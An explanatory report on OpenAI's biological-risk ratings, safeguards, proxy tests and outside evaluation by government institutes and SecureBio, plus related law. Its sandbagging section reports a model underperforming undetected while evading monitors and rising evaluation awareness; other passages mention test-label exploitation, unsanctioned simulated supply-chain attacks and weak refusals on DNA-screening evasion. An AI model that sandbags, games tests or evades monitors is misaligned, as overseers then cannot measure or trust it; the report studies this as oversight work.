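OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse requests connected with weapons and to avoid giving detailed, actionable help with dual-use biology, which can be used in medicine as well as weapons development. A fast classifier checked all of the product's traffic for biological content and sent any it found to a slower reasoning model, which could block an unsafe answer. The company also scanned conversations for accounts to ban, set up a bounty for jailbreaks that worked across many questions, and added security around the version without refusals. It planned a less restricted version for vetted organisations in biodefence and the life sciences.

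No layer was reliable enough alone. The model responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates, which left about one in eight for the other layers to catch. The fast classifier recognised 96% of biology-related content in OpenAI's tests, so about 4% would not have reached the reasoning model. OpenAI counted on attackers needing prolonged questioning, which would give it time to detect the misuse and ban the account. That is plausible for a novice who needs constant help, but less so for an expert who needs only a few answers.

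### Caution, or tests that cannot settle the question

OpenAI gave the High rating as a precaution because its tests could not settle whether it was warranted. Acting before there was proof made sense given the consequences of a mistake either way. If the rating was wrong, the main harm is that legitimate researchers get less detailed answers on subjects such as vaccine development. If OpenAI had wrongly withheld the rating, it could have released a dangerous product without adequate protection.

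The uncertainty has lasted, which is less reassuring. More than a year later, OpenAI again described the High rating for GPT-6 Astra as precautionary and said that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. The models now outscore most of the experts on several written tests. Those scores are good evidence of knowledge, but OpenAI still cannot say how much of that knowledge a novice could use.

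### How the ratings changed

In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for biological risk and o1 Medium, both on the older four-level scale. When it released o3 in April 2025, it judged that the model had not reached High. It treated ChatGPT Agent as High that July, and then GPT-5's reasoning model. By July 2026 the rating covered all three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. GPT-6 Astra and the two GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, received the same rating later that year. The High rating began as a precaution for one product and is now normal for new models, so it no longer separates OpenAI's strongest models from its cheaper ones.

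An exception was gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. OpenAI cannot monitor copies that run on other people's computers or stop users from retraining them. So before release, its researchers retrained the larger model as an attacker might, first to stop refusing requests and then to do biological tasks with access to a web browser. The retrained model still performed worse than o3 overall and added little to what other open-weight models could do, so OpenAI judged it below High.

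This test matched the access attackers would have, but the safety margin was small. OpenAI had just described the models before ChatGPT Agent as on the cusp of High, so performing worse than o3 did not put gpt-oss far below the threshold. OpenAI also cannot recall the weights if someone finds a better way to train them.

### How OpenAI tests for Critical

The "Critical" rating concerns novel threats and work done without people. OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, which helped it define five bottlenecks to watch: creative ideas, novel design, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. All four tests it used to decide whether GPT-6 Astra was Critical concern design. In each test, the model receives some experimental data and has to predict results it has not seen.

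| What the model predicts | Preliminary threshold | GPT-6 Astra's best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Which variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly | 0.60 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well coronavirus proteins enable entry into animal cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations will appear as viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

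Astra missed every threshold, and on the gene-therapy test it did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Three of the tests use unpublished data, so the model could not have looked up the answers. OpenAI wrote that setting thresholds for those three was difficult. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for the evolution test. The thresholds are therefore based largely on expert opinion about harmless proxy tasks, with no direct evidence of the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

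OpenAI has had to replace two earlier tests. In one, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one was correct. Some development versions inferred this from a label in the test software. The finished Astra scored zero, down from 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Picking one candidate at random would be right a fifth of the time, so the zero probably reflects Astra's approach to the task more than its knowledge of biology. The other test compared the model's DNA designs using another program's predictions, so a model could score well by exploiting that program's mistakes.

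Laboratory results published on November 24, 2026 are another reason not to read too much into low proxy scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence that proteins designed by GPT-6 models bound to five targets. A zero on a binding test therefore did not mean that the model family lacked related design skills, though designing a protein that binds is very far from designing a pathogen.

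For GPT-6.2, OpenAI began assessing some of the other bottlenecks. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Stephen Turner (2026) quoted OpenAI's descriptions of three new assessments. In Bio-Probe, which uses 21 private experimental results from seven academics, the model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and it receives separate scores for accuracy and novelty. OpenAI hopes EUREKA-Bench will reveal scientific creativity that could lead to threats nobody has anticipated.

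The third assessment, by Sequitur Research, comes closest to testing the part of the Critical definition about working without people. GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of work on three harmless organisms in a simulated, well-equipped laboratory, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no further guidance after it started. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for concern. It calls all three assessments exploratory, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists "additional informational assessments" separately from the tests for High and Critical. The simulation also doesn't show whether the model could run a real laboratory.

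OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a railfree GPT-6.2 Astra in a secure setting. They gave it short, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialist knowledge might, to see whether it would offer sensitive ideas about existing or new threats. According to the passage Turner quoted, they found it weak at this and said it struggled to combine known concepts creatively. OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could draw attention to dangerous ideas. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders have only the two experts' verdict to go on. The exercise also imitated a novice's prompts, whereas the Critical definition partly concerns what an expert could achieve with the model's help.

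OpenAI treats uncertainty differently at the High and Critical levels. It rated ChatGPT Agent High without proof that the model had met the threshold, but it kept GPT-6 Astra below Critical because the model missed preliminary thresholds on four proxy tests. The scores support that conclusion, and most were well short of the thresholds. But a High rating still allows release with safeguards, while a Critical one could halt development, so OpenAI has much more to lose by being cautious at the Critical level.

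### Whether models underperform on purpose

All these results assume that the model performed as well as it could. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that GPT-6.2's scores had slipped slightly on the High tests and improved only a little on the Critical ones. He worried that the models might recognise the tests and deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. He doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating but was not confident.

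Mowshowitz offered no direct evidence of sandbagging in biology, but it is a realistic possibility. In experiments where OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform without being caught. Mowshowitz also noted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had.

Some evidence suggests that the tests did not understate the models' ability. On the three Critical tests with unpublished data, a version of GPT-6 Astra without refusals scored about the same as the ordinary one, and SecureBio independently found no distinct step change in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological ability. But neither result rules out that a model held back in every test. Training the model on the relevant tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would be a stronger check, because training that rewards correct answers makes it harder for a model to keep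 giving wrong ones. The 2025 framework does not require this training for models like Astra.

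## Checks by governments and independent evaluators

Government institutes and independent organisations also test OpenAI's models for biological risk, often before release. They can catch problems that OpenAI missed, and they give the public some independent evidence. But OpenAI's framework leaves most outside testing to the company's discretion, and no American or British tester can stop a release.

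### The agreement with the US government

On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. The institute and companies would also research how to evaluate models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. US AISI planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies and to work closely with its British counterpart, UK AISI, in doing so.

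When NIST announced the agreements, it did not mention any power to delay or block a release. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding. OpenAI could therefore release a model despite the institute's concerns.

In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable national security risks, including biological weapons. The agreement with OpenAI remained in place. In May 2026, CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted a spokesperson who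 called the partnership with OpenAI "ongoing".

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments of various companies' models, including some unreleased ones, but participation was still voluntary, according to Tom's Hardware. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published the text as of September 10, so outsiders could not judge how the government intended to test the models.

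### The joint test of o1

The most detailed public example of a government test is from December 2024, when US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's o1. For biology, US AISI used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks. One of these was ProtocolQA, which OpenAI also uses. For the questions on genetic sequences and cloning, US AISI gave o1 specialist software because the human experts had access to such tools.

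| Task | o1 compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| Reading tables in research papers | Similar |
| Reading figures in research papers | Weaker |
| Troubleshooting laboratory protocols | Weaker |
| Working with DNA and protein sequences | Weaker, but close with software |
| Planning molecular cloning | Weaker on single attempts, similar when US AISI took the most common of 20 answers |

US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that o1 had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. o1's scores generally fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had helped it. But some of its wrong answers were very close, such as 380 when the correct length was 379.

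These results are consistent with OpenAI's Medium rating for o1, but they cannot confirm it. LAB-Bench covers ordinary research, and US AISI wrote that it remained uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk. US AISI recommended experiments in which people do practical laboratory work with a model's help. The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The institutes adapted their software to compensate, but they had limited time with the model and wrote that a better-optimised version might do better.

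UK AISI ran its own biological tests and chose not to publish the findings. Both institutes shared initial results with OpenAI before it released o1. They warned readers not to treat their report as a judgment on whether o1 was safe to release, which OpenAI still had to decide.

### ChatGPT Agent and later models

In 2025, CAISI and UK AISI examined ChatGPT Agent's safeguards, according to a post OpenAI published that September about its partnerships with them. CAISI found two security vulnerabilities that an attacker could have combined to take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

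From May 2025, UK AISI tried to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, first for ChatGPT Agent and then for GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models that did not refuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. UK AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, which OpenAI used to improve the system. This was much deeper access than outside testers usually get, and it let UK AISI test whether the safeguards work, which is the most important part of the decision once a model is rated High. The public account comes from OpenAI, so readers cannot tell how serious the remaining weaknesses were.

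UK AISI has continued to test OpenAI's models before release, and OpenAI included the institute's work on alignment and monitoring in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models. In December, the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which gave results with the cyber safeguards disabled. Neither report covers biology, but the first shows that the institute can publish findings that reflect badly on OpenAI.

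### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

The nonprofit SecureBio assessed the biological risk of GPT-6.2 Astra as an outside evaluator. OpenAI gave it access on October 26, 2026, and SecureBio delivered its first findings four days later. It received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published a summary on December 2.

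SecureBio tested versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. One had the full protections of the public product. Another had no biological classifiers, but the model could still refuse requests. A "railfree" version had neither the classifiers nor the model's own refusals.

On SecureBio's virology test, the first version without classifiers scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. It did equally well on an updated test designed to make shortcuts harder. Scores improved modestly on a test about human pathogens but fell on molecular biology and on highly specialised biological knowledge. SecureBio also asked the railfree version to rebuild biological AI tools from the published papers describing them. It scored between 77.9% and 106.6% on these tasks, in some cases exceeding the published baseline.

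The virology result also provides a check on OpenAI's own numbers. SecureBio left out questions that the model refused, and by that method GPT-6 Astra had scored about three points lower, or roughly 58%. OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra give about 60% on the same basis, so the two organisations seem to have measured much the same thing. But SecureBio wrote the virology test that OpenAI uses, so their agreement shows only that OpenAI ran the test properly.

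SecureBio's most important finding was that the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the hazardous requests in the group's benchmark on evading the screening of DNA orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them before release, even with the classifiers off. Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous material in a request with something harmless and then helped, but SecureBio warned that such help could still serve a harmful purpose. The railfree version scored 69.8% on the benchmark, so the model was capable of giving substantial help.

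After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a revised version that refused every request even with the classifiers off. Versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so ordinary users could have exploited the weakness only by getting past the classifiers. SecureBio pointed out that attackers may do this with a jailbreak, and that OpenAI can switch the classifiers off for trusted customers. In those cases, the model's own refusals would be an important remaining layer of protection.

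This is good evidence that outside testing can improve a model before release, even in three weeks. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI fixed the underlying problem, because the revised version got its perfect score on the same benchmark that had exposed the problem. SecureBio makes it harder for developers to train a model just to pass the benchmark by giving them only overall scores, forbidding them to train on its tests and keeping some tasks entirely private. These rules cannot guarantee that the model will refuse other dangerous requests.

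### What outside testers are allowed to do

An outside evaluator may have only some of the following: access to a model, freedom to choose the tests, freedom to publish the results, and power over the model's release. The table shows how much of each SecureBio and the government institutes have had.

| | SecureBio | US AISI, now CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Yes, including a railfree version | Yes, under a voluntary agreement | Yes, including prototypes of safeguards |
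| Freedom of method | Yes | Yes, in the o1 test | Yes, in the o1 test |
| Publication | Publishes its own report, with limited redactions | Published its o1 results | Published some results but withheld its o1 biology findings |
| Power over the release | None | None | None |

SecureBio's rights are the clearest because it has published its terms. It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and writing, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but have no authority to hide poor results. SecureBio withholds information that could help an attacker. It sometimes accepts payment for the cost of testing, which it discloses, but refuses funding that depends on the results.

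OpenAI also uses outsiders in its own assessment, such as Sequitur and the two pandemic experts, but it reports their findings itself in the system card. An evaluator that publishes separately is a stronger check, because OpenAI cannot choose which findings to include or how to describe them.

Outside checks matter because developers' own reports can leave out much of what a reader needs. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several reports with STREAM, a set of reporting standards for chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form biorisk questions. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro also fell short, meeting at most 5 of 19 criteria for any test.

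### Time, access and independence

Outside testers often have very little time. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, criticised the practice of giving outside testers only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argued that such tests miss dangers that arise while a company is developing a model and using it internally.

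This objection is strongest for models that might act against their developer. When the concern is biological misuse by the public, the final version is the right one to test, because it is the one people will use. The short schedule is still a problem because it leaves little time to act on a bad result. OpenAI could correct a refusal problem in GPT-6.2 Astra within weeks. If SecureBio had found that the model was far more capable than OpenAI thought, OpenAI might have needed new safeguards or a delay, but SecureBio could not have required either.

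Evaluators also get access only if OpenAI invites them. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that test or study AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the subjects of the assessments as alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so the pilot is not specifically about biology.

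Researchers told NPR that the access fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise.

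OpenAI has also set out principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before publication, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is reasonable when a report could show attackers how to defeat a safeguard. But if OpenAI releases the model before fixing the problem, people may be using it with no way of knowing about its weaknesses.

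The checks are also not fully independent of one another. Both OpenAI's rating and SecureBio's own assessment use SecureBio's virology test. SecureBio is also part of a consortium that will supply biological tests, including this one, to the European Commission, and it had an earlier contract with CAISI. Few organisations have the necessary expertise, so some overlap is hard to avoid. But if the virology test overstates or understates the danger, the same error could affect OpenAI, SecureBio and the Commission.

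### The case for testing by the developer

OpenAI knows its models better than outsiders do and can test them throughout development. US AISI and UK AISI had to spend part of their limited time working around o1's technical problems. A developer can also repeat its automated tests quickly whenever a model changes, whereas the Los Alamos study published its pilot results 17 months after it was announced.

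Keeping tests inside the company also limits how many people see hazardous information or handle a model without safeguards. That is a good reason to choose outside testers carefully, but not to exclude government institutes, which are used to handling sensitive material, or a specialist such as SecureBio, which already has rules for withholding it.

These advantages justify having OpenAI run the first and most frequent tests, but not leaving the final decision to OpenAI alone, since it can share its models and technical knowledge with an outside body, as it did with UK AISI. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to conduct evaluations before release and support independent assessments. The company has also promised to develop industry standards "with or without government support".

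### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain in it how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can meet the disclosure requirement by saying so. Lawmakers removed a proposal for annual independent audits before passing the bill. The state can fine companies for breaking the law, including for failing to follow their own frameworks, but SB 53 does not require them to get state approval before a release.

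OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, including biological ones. They can skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment, or if they search early for suitable evaluators and cannot find any. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Under the Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it in Europe, but companies do not need the Commission's permission before release.

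OpenAI's commitments at the US federal level are still voluntary. It was one of six companies that signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord includes independent audits, but Duball described the approach as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies later agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. The auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

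Congress is considering stronger rules. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the AI policy publication Transformer compared three proposals, none of which was law as of December 4, 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
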